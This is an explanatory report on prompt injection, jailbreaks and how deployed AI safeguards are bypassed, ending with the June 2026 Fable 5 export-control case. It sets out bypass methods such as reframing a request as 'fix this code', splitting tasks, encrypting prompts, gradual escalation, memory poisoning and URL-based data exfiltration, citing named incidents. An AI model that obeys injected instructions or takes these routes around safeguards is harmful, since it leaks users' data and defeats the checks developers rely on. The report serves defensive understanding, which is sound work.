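# Prompt-injection bypasses of deployed AI safeguards, and what a red-team result that surfaces only known vulnerabilities shows

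## Safeguards, prompt injection and red teams: the background

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do something its developer tries to prevent, and it usually comes from the model's own user. Both are ways around safeguards, the measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can use. A bypass is any input that gets past a safeguard, whether serious or trivial.

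In June 2026 a bypass led the US government to put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The bypass had turned up mostly known software flaws, and Anthropic, outside experts and officials disagreed over whether that was a serious failure. The debate involves two fields, AI safety and software security, which use some of the same words to mean different things.

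### How developers guard a deployed model

When someone types a question into an AI application, the model also receives instructions from the company that runs the application. The company writes these in ordinary language and places them before the question. They cover what the assistant is for, what tone it should take and which subjects it should avoid. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls these instructions the system prompt in its catalogue of attacks on AI. A system prompt is easy to change, but it reaches the model as text, in the same stream as the user's input.

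Refusal training alters the model itself. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an idea of how well this works without other safeguards. On the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so about one attack in twelve got through. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These tests consist of deliberate attacks, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

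Developers therefore surround the model with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules separating permitted from forbidden content. They produce training examples from those rules, train the classifier on them, and check that it still flags dangerous material. An early design, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired a classifier on the user's input with another that monitored the model's output as it appeared. Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each output together with the conversation around it, since an attacker can make an answer look harmless on its own. It also runs the check that needs more computation only on content that a lighter one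 has already flagged.

It is hard to decide which cybersecurity requests a classifier should block because much of the work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited use includes ransomware and sabotage of power grids. High-risk dual use, which the classifiers also aim to block, includes writing attack code and breaking into a client's network under contract. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools already find; Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but blocks a large fraction. Benign use includes debugging and similar tasks. The low-risk and benign requests that are blocked fall within a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive.

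Account monitoring and access limits apply to users more than to single messages. Companies review logged use for patterns of abuse, and NIST lists possible responses, including bans, identity checks and caps on the number of queries. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Access limits determine who gets a capability at all. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

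Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the combination "defense in depth", meaning that each layer is imperfect but together they make misuse very difficult. The degree of difficulty depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent, and NIST warns that detection systems may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

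### Two requests on their way through

Suppose a programmer attaches a file in Anthropic's app and asks Fable 5 why a function crashes on an empty list. The app adds its system prompt, and classifiers check the question and everything else the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, this includes files, web search results, stored memory and content from connected services. Debugging is in the benign group, so normally no classifier fires and nothing in the request triggers the model's refusal training. A classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it, but the programmer sees only the fix.

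A second user asks the same model for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. A classifier flags the request before or during the reply. By default, the app then sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, tells the user about the switch, and stays with Opus until the user changes back. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and can also block the request. If a company uses Fable 5 through the programming interface, the switch happens only if the company has set it up. Otherwise, its software receives a refusal notice, which has the category "cyber" in an example from Anthropic's developer guide. If the classifiers had missed the request, the model's training to refuse such requests would still have been an obstacle. The last safeguard, monitoring, cannot take back an answer, but it can lead Anthropic to close the account.

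Because the checks cover everything the model reads, a web page or a file can trigger a block that the user did nothing to cause, and it can also cause worse problems than a block.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow the instruction even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in content that the model reads, such as a web page, email or file. In direct prompt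 injection, the user types the text, for instance to make a shop's chatbot drop the rules in its system prompt.

A jailbreak is meant to make a model produce forbidden output. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes it as extra text wrapped around a request that the model would otherwise refuse. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviours with a single technique. The best-known universal jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", a role-play text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any forbidden question.

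Journalists and researchers often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Official definitions also differ. According to SC Media, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, but notes that a hidden instruction in a document can rely on the same tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes the two and reports separate tests for each.

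The techniques overlap, so the wording of an attack does not always show which kind it is. The roles of the people involved are a better guide. In a jailbreak, the user is an adversary who wants the forbidden answer, and any harm usually falls on someone else, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. Willison (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, relays an example from Microsoft in which a scammer emails someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their inbox. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to output a malicious link, which the user may click because they trust the summary.

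That difference determines which safeguards can help. Banning the account would punish the victim and not affect the scammer, who never had an account. A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects would find little to flag in an email summary. Good results against one threat therefore do not imply good results against the other. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23%. This figure is not comparable to the 91.5% for cyber jailbreaks because the attacks and the scoring differ.

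Loose terms also make the wider statistics harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are fairly few. If the category includes jailbreaks, we cannot tell from the ranking whether practitioners fear hostile users or hostile web pages. The Fable 5 bypass was a jailbreak by the definitions used here, because Amazon researchers prompted the model themselves and no third party had planted anything for it to read.

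### Red teams and the vocabulary of software flaws

A red-team exercise is an authorised attempt to make a system fail so that its owner can find and fix the weaknesses. Microsoft set up a red team for AI systems in 2018, and by January 2025 it had examined 100 generative AI models and products. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Some red-teaming is now automated. OpenAI, for example, uses a model called GPT-Red to write attacks on its other models.

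An exercise that finds nothing proves much less than a successful attack, which proves that a weakness exists. NIST cautions that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck would find, and that each evaluation describes a model at a single moment, before new attack techniques appear.

If the model under test is good at security work, a successful bypass may produce a list of vulnerabilities in other people's software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its makers never intended. Once a vulnerability is public, it usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the vulnerability, for example to run commands on someone else's machine. A patch is a change to the program that fixes the vulnerability, and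 a machine stays exposed until its owner installs it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it and no patch exists.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate tasks, and a model may do either with old flaws or new ones. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, and the model scored 100%. The company worried that material from the test might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this second test, the model also found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them in an attack. It had special access for that test, with looser limits than ordinary users get, but the case shows that a test of skill with known flaws can also reveal unknown ones.

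A flaw can still cause harm after it becomes public. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report, or by using the patch to find the mistake it fixes.

### Two senses of "known vulnerability"

The phrase "known vulnerability" can refer to a bug in a program or to a weakness in an AI model. Log4Shell is a software bug in a widely used Java logging library. The bug became public in December 2021, and security scanners now detect it routinely. If a model finds Log4Shell in a company's old server code, it has found a known software vulnerability, which may be useful to the company but is not a new discovery.

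The second sense concerns tricks that work on models. NIST lists two open-source tools, Garak and PyRIT, that help developers look for such weaknesses. If a tool of this kind tries "Do Anything Now" on a new model and gets a forbidden answer, the test has shown that a known attack, meaning one documented before the exercise, still works. OpenAI guards against this with regression tests, which check that Astra resists the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

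Accounts of the Fable 5 affair use "vulnerability" in two senses. CNAS calls the jailbreak "the vulnerability", while Anthropic uses "vulnerabilities" for the software flaws that the jailbroken model identified. A reader of both could easily conclude that Anthropic had left a known flaw in its safeguards, when the known flaws were in the code that the model examined.

Whether a jailbreak is new doesn't determine whether the software bugs found with it are new. A new jailbreak may yield only known bugs, and one that has circulated for years may lead a capable model to a zero-day. A known bug is usually less alarming as the product of a bypass, because attackers could have found it by other means. But a jailbreak that still works tends to reflect worse on the developer if it was already known, because the developer had time to prepare for it.

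How much a finding like the one in June 2026 should count depends on three questions: how bypasses get past layered safeguards, what a result containing only known vulnerabilities does and doesn't show about a model, and how much useful work a patch for the bypass also blocks.

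## How injected or reworded text gets past a safeguard

Almost every bypass depends on one or both of two properties of language models. First, developers use examples to teach a model to refuse and a classifier to block, so rewording a prohibited request can get it through without changing its substance. Second, a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. Jailbreaks mainly use the first property and indirect injections the second.

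### A line learned from examples

A safety classifier gives each request x a score s(x) and blocks the request if the score is at least a threshold t. Training adjusts the function s until the developer's forbidden examples score high and the permitted ones score low. For any other request, the score is an extrapolation from those examples.

The developer wants to prevent harmful answers, however the request is worded. Two requests, x and x′, can lead to the same harmful answer while sharing hardly any words. A perfect classifier would give them similar scores, but training doesn't guarantee this. If the training examples include many versions of x and nothing resembling x′, the score s(x) may be far above the threshold and s(x′) far below it. An attacker who keeps rewording a request needs to find only one such x′.

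Adding a safety margin means lowering the threshold t. This catches rewordings that used to score just under the threshold, but it also produces more false positives and still misses requests that score close to zero.

Refusal training has the same weakness, because the model also learned from examples when to decline. But a large model understands more than a small classifier, so it may recognise what a disguised request is really asking for. This can also work against the developer, because if the model understands a disguised request and the classifier doesn't, the classifier lets it through and the model is able to carry it out.

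Some injected texts get past a classifier at any threshold because their wording is innocent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early injections were blunt orders placed on a web page, but as models improved, injections came to resemble the messages that con artists send to office staff. In a 2025 example reported to OpenAI by outside researchers, an email about a staff restructuring mixed routine tasks with a request for an employee's details, and stated that the assistant had authority to handle them. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss such messages, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A real personnel department could send much the same email. Whether it is an attack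 depends on who sent it and where the data would go, and a classifier that reads only the text doesn't have that information.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When a conventional database receives a command and its data through separate channels, it never runs the data as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes this problem in an agent, a model that can use tools and take actions. When the agent reads a web page, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the same network layers process them all. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, but a model may not follow the ranking.

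A model can hold information that distinguishes instructions from data without reliably acting on it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) looked for this information using probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes could distinguish instructions from data even after the researchers changed the content and format of the text. Altering the internal activity at random positions had little effect on attacks, but altering it at the injected text, or just before the agent acted, made them succeed less often. These corrections transferred poorly from one channel of incoming text to another, so a repair made for emails may not work for web pages.

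Models from different companies share the weakness. In July 2026 the research institute AI Now reported that a single injection, hidden in a folder of code that a user asked an agent to review, worked unchanged on four models: Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newsletter openmatter notes that this was a laboratory result with the agents running in autonomous mode, where they act without asking the user. AI Now concluded that no model update will fix the problem. But success on four models can't show that training will never remove the weakness, and OpenAI's internal scores for Astra suggest that training at least makes injections fail more often.

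A safeguard can also be a detector outside the model that looks for injections. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* warns that a detector trained to separate clean inputs from injected ones shows only that an injection is present, and an injection can be present without controlling the response. The detector might flag a news article that quotes a malicious instruction, for instance, even though the model would have summarised it correctly. A developer who blocks everything the detector flags will keep users from harmless pages, but ignoring the kinds of alerts that are usually harmless will let some real attacks through.

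### What each safeguard reads and what it misses

Each common family of bypass keeps something from at least one of the layers that guard a model.

The stated purpose is the easiest part of a request to change. Someone who wants attack code can call the request coursework, authorised testing or a repair job, and a request to fix code got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Input classifiers and refusal training fail here because neither can verify the user's purpose. An output classifier has a better chance, since a working attack program looks the same whatever reason the user gave. But with dual-use work, a defender and an attacker may want identical output, and then only information from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or account history, can distinguish them.

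Users can also divide a forbidden task into parts that look harmless separately and assemble the results themselves. A classifier that scores one request at a time never receives the whole task, and the model has little reason to refuse any single part. If the parts all appear in one conversation, a classifier that reads each output along with the preceding exchange, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* design does, can connect them. If the user spreads the parts over several conversations, account monitoring may still link them. If the parts go to different companies' models, no single developer has enough of the record to notice the attempt.

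Disguising or encoding a request hides its meaning from the classifier. In August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI published one such technique, which it calls cryptographic context injection, and demonstrated it on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* explains that guardrails classify the text of a prompt without executing anything, and that encrypted text contains nothing they recognise as harmful. Gemini decrypted the text with its code-execution tool. Its answer was also encrypted, so the output filter could not read it. The researchers obtained several paragraphs of material that Gemini normally withholds.

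Both filters missed the plain text because it appeared only after the input check and before the output check, when the model's tool decrypted it. A classifier that reads tool results could have caught it there. Refusal training was the only safeguard that acted on the plain text, and it failed too. Adversa's explanation is that the model treated the decrypted text as more credible because it came from the model's own tool rather than from a user.

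Google's record in this case is hard to assess. Adversa did not report the problem to the company, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but by August the technique worked less often. The researchers don't know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model or done both. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, writes that the improvements had not fully fixed the problem.

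In gradual escalation, the user starts with an acceptable subject and goes slightly further with each of many messages. A classifier that scores only the newest message finds little difference from the one before, and the model's earlier answers serve as precedents. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can compare the end with the beginning, and account monitoring can detect a user who repeats the pattern.

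An attacker can also exploit a delay between messages in an indirect injection. Google had trained Gemini not to change its long-term memory on a document's instructions unless the user explicitly approved. Fudzilla reports that in 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got around this by making the change conditional on something the user would naturally do later in the conversation. Gemini then stored false facts about the user. Google replied that such an attack was unlikely because it depended on tricking someone into summarising a malicious document.

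Unlike the other families, attacks that put instructions in retrieved content don't involve a user asking for anything wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the conversation and only has to place text where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a document or a database record. As with the scam email described earlier, classifiers for dangerous subjects and account monitoring find little to flag. The defense then depends on the model's training to separate instructions from data, which models do unreliably. If that fails, the last chance to prevent harm is when the agent tries to act.

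### From a web page to an attacker's server

OpenAI analyses indirect injections in terms of a source and a sink, and an attacker needs both. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page. The sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party. Adversa connected the two as follows in its demonstration against Grok.

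A user asks Grok to summarise a web page on which an attacker has placed encrypted instructions. Grok fetches the page and adds its text to the model's context, which is all the input the model uses to generate its next words. The context also holds the user's current conversation, and Grok has access to the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier. Nothing harmful has happened yet, but the same model now has access to both untrusted text and private data.

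Next, Grok runs its code tool on the encrypted text and gets back readable instructions. Because these arrive as output from its own tool, Grok is less likely to treat them with any caution it applies to text from a stranger's page. The instructions are to gather the private data and open a web address that contains it.

An attacker can steal data by getting an AI agent to open a web address that contains it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry data as well as a destination, and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Once the agent opens the address, the attacker only has to read the log to get the data. The user doesn't click on anything and receives no warning.

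Three layers could have stopped this sequence. The input filter could have blocked the prompt, but it received only encrypted text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes this as a limit of any guardrail that scans input as static text. The model could have declined to follow the instructions. The system could have asked the user before sending private data to an unfamiliar server. Adversa puts most of the blame on the lack of this confirmation step, because xAI's framework let text from an untrusted page control a tool with internet access.

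The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) reports that the attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and xAI may have changed the model during those months. Even at 20%, an attacker's page would still collect a great deal of private conversation.

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June, wrote again on 4 and 10 August, and reproduced the attack on 19 August. SecurityWeek reports that xAI never responded, while The AI Downside reports that the company acknowledged receipt. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) found on 20 August that the assistant was still leaking data, so there was no fix whose durability could be tested.

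OpenAI says most attacks of this type on ChatGPT fail because its safety training causes the agent to refuse. If the agent follows the injected instructions anyway, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect outgoing requests that would carry information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI gives no figures for how often either safeguard succeeds. Because Safe Url does not need to recognise the injection, encrypting the instructions does not help an attacker get past it.

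### The agent attacks reported in July

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four findings from July 2026. One is a backdoor that researchers trained into a freely downloadable model. It is not prompt injection, because the flaw was in the model's weights and didn't have to be introduced through text when the model was used. The other three concern the material and permissions surrounding a model.

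Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in accounts where the user is already logged in. In late April, the security firm LayerX showed that a different extension could take control of it, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) calls this a real improvement because an attacker can no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But three of the permitted tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar, and the extension still did not verify that the user had requested them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the patch did not restrict who could make requests.

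Another firm, Manifold Security, reported the remaining gap on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and closed it, on the grounds that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and would stay open until a complete fix. The Hacker News found the gap still present in the 7 July version, and Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July. The user still has to approve the task in the default mode, so a careful user may stop it, but switching on "Act without asking" removes that step.

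Manifold classifies the flaw as indirect prompt injection, although it is a borderline case because the attacker triggers instructions that Anthropic wrote instead of writing text for the model. The flaw works identically with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, so refusal training would not remove it. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to an agent on one's computer. A hostile browser extension could use the flaw to run code on that computer or on another one logged into the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features let the web direct an agent on the computer in the same way.

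In the second July finding, researchers sent emails to an inbox they had connected to an AI agent, and in more than half of the cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user. Unlike an ordinary injection, a false memory also influences later conversations. A classifier checking those conversations for suspicious web pages or emails would find none, because the instruction now comes from the agent's own notes. A safeguard therefore has to act when the agent writes the memory, for instance by asking the user to confirm it.

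The third finding, from the firm PromptArmor, was about connectors, which link assistants to services such as Gmail or Slack. Of 2,517 connectors that PromptArmor tracked, 931 changed within six weeks, and vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. The model reads these descriptions to decide when to use a tool. A company can therefore review what an agent is able to reach, approve it, and be running something different a month later, though PromptArmor's study doesn't demonstrate an attack.

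### Fixes that a variant got around

*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (Goodin, 2026) describes a repeating pattern in which researchers find an attack, the company adds a guardrail that stops it, and a small change makes the attack work again. Goodin attributes this pattern to companies building guardrails in reaction to particular attacks.

Researchers at the security firm Radware found that a single email could cause ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to leak data from a user's inbox through web addresses, an attack they called ShadowLeak. OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from modifying the addresses it opened. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Zvika Babo of Radware got around this rule with ZombieAgent, a variant that leaked data using only unmodified addresses. The rule had blocked one method of leaking data but left another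 available. OpenAI received a report of ZombieAgent in September 2025 and fixed the problem in mid-December.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a broader rule. ChatGPT may open an address automatically only if a separate web index, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent must try a different site or the user sees a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites inadequate, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere.

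This rule covers more variants because it applies to any address, whatever instructions led the agent to it. But OpenAI says the rule protects only against leaks through the address itself and does not make a page's content trustworthy. Rehberger, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, recommends also preventing repeated visits to the same address, and accepts that a limited leak would still be possible. He adds that the protection works only in products whose developers know about it and use it.

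Grok had a similar problem earlier. In 2024 Rehberger reported a way to leak users' data from it. That method later stopped working, but he then found a variant that worked. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reports that three consenting users reproduced the variant on the first attempt. xAI had meanwhile added each user's name, handle and region to the system prompt, so the variant could always leak at least those. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

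Microsoft's Copilot assistants had a series of similar flaws, though these are weaker evidence that fixes fail. Varonis' *CoSnitch* presents the third Copilot flaw that the security firm disclosed in 2026, after Reprompt and SearchLeak. All three required only that a user click once on a link that looked legitimate. Reprompt got past Copilot's guardrails by repeating a request. SearchLeak combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws, and Microsoft patched it in June, according to TechRadar. Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the SearchLeak patch, so CoSnitch can't be a variant devised to defeat that patch. The three flaws point to a common weakness in the products' design, and Microsoft had to find and close each route separately.

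Microsoft took eight months to fix CoSnitch. The German site Fame Systems reports that Microsoft quietly made a partial fix in February and a full one on 18 August. Until then, a page that a user asked Copilot to summarise could write to the assistant's memory, and Varonis found that the entries survived a password change. A new password locks out someone who stole the old one, but it doesn't remove text the attacker has already stored in the account.

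Coding agents have also needed repeated repairs. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, counts three patches in one year for the same underlying flaw in Cursor, a popular programming tool. It also describes a flaw in Amazon's coding agent Kiro. After the user approved fetching a web page, the agent changed a settings file that controls what code it runs. A warning sometimes appeared, but the change took effect whatever the user answered. Amazon deployed a fix on 3 April and published its advisory on 22 July.

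Published cases like these overstate how often patches fail, because researchers who try to get around a patch and fail usually write nothing. Still, the repairs that failed share a flaw. OpenAI's first rule on addresses and Anthropic's list of nine tasks both blocked the form that an attack had taken but left untrusted parties with a way to reach private data.

### Criminal use

Nearly everything above comes from researchers who attacked their own accounts or those of volunteers. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited CoSnitch, and openmatter says the same about AI Now's injection. There is less evidence of criminal use in 2026, and it mostly concerns tools and attempts.

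*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents. According to SecurityWeek, Google has found that malicious prompt injections are becoming more common but remain unsophisticated. Neither finding shows how many attacks succeeded. A malicious instruction on a web page shows that someone tried, but an agent may ignore it. Some successful thefts may also have gone unnoticed, since an attack like the one on Grok leaves the victim with a normal summary and no warning.

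SC Media describes a jailbreak service called Kriminal, which operates on the open web and sells access by subscription or by the message. It gets around guardrails by renting legitimate AI models. Its existence suggests that some people will pay for a bypass even though they could try to write one themselves or run a freely available model with no safeguards.

On 7 July, openmatter reports, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI agents, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The entry shows that attackers are interested in the software around AI models. The attacks may not have involved prompt injection, though, because an attacker who can break into an agent's software directly does not need to mislead the model inside it.

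## The June 2026 Fable 5 case: what was tested, what was found and what followed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave its trusted partners Mythos 5, the version without the safety classifiers. According to AWS (2026), these partners already had access to the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. They belong to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. For everyone else, Fable's safeguards were the main barrier to using Mythos's hacking capabilities.

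Anthropic and the government both had reason to expect that someone would get past those safeguards. Anthropic wrote at launch that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. CNAS points out that the company had disclosed a jailbreak by the UK's AI Security Institute in the model card, the technical document that accompanies a release. The institute took hours to make the jailbreak work in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

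### The Amazon test

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a bypass. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and sells access to its models. On 15 June, TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) noted that Amazon's paper on the bypass was not public, and Amazon does not appear to have published it since.

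The most detailed description comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. Anthropic showed her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it.

According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with flaws that already had CVE numbers, and new code in which the researchers had planted vulnerabilities. They asked the models to "review the code for security issues", and Fable refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable complied. In several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

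Asking a model to repair code can reveal a vulnerability because the model has to find the flaw before it can fix it. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that an attacker could find weaknesses in a program the same way. The attacker would give the model someone else's code and compare the repaired version with the original to see where the flaws were, but would still have to work out how to exploit them.

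Other descriptions of the test leave parts out. Kahn mentions only code with known vulnerabilities, while Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions only deliberately insecure code. Wong's readers could think the whole test was artificial, but part of it used real software. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the researchers got Fable to turn its output into scripts, but Moussouris describes that step as manual. The two accounts therefore differ on how much of an attacker's work the model did, and outsiders cannot settle this without the paper.

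Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose decision she criticised. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and no second outside expert has checked her description. She has also been inconsistent about whether to call the method a guardrail bypass, though this doesn't cast doubt on the steps she describes. On her company's site she wrote that requests to fix bugs and test patches are "not a guardrail bypass", but in the TechCrunch article she called the method "a guardrail bypass technique".

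### From the first calls to the shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' sources. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday to try to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks were also vague, but neither source mentions the other's version.

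At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) describes a copy of the letter. Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

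The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The company's other models stayed online.

US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this applies to a person who sends a model a prompt and gets an answer, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The essay also points out that Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted the citizens of every foreign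 country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

### What Anthropic knew and whether it refused

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that, according to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also thought Anthropic's position was inconsistent, since the company had lobbied for the government to regulate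 Mythos as a cyberweapon. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Sacks said he believed this after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. It matches what an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios. That source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. CNAS likewise reports that the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

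Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept Fable online until the order arrived, but they disagree about what the government had told the company by then. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak. But Anthropic had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Moussouris's account suggests that she received the Amazon paper before the order. Anthropic therefore probably understood the technique, even if the government had explained little.

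Fixing the bypass was much slower than withdrawing the model. Anthropic announced a retrained classifier on 30 June, eighteen days after the order. If the company really had 90 minutes, taking Fable down was probably the only request it could have met.

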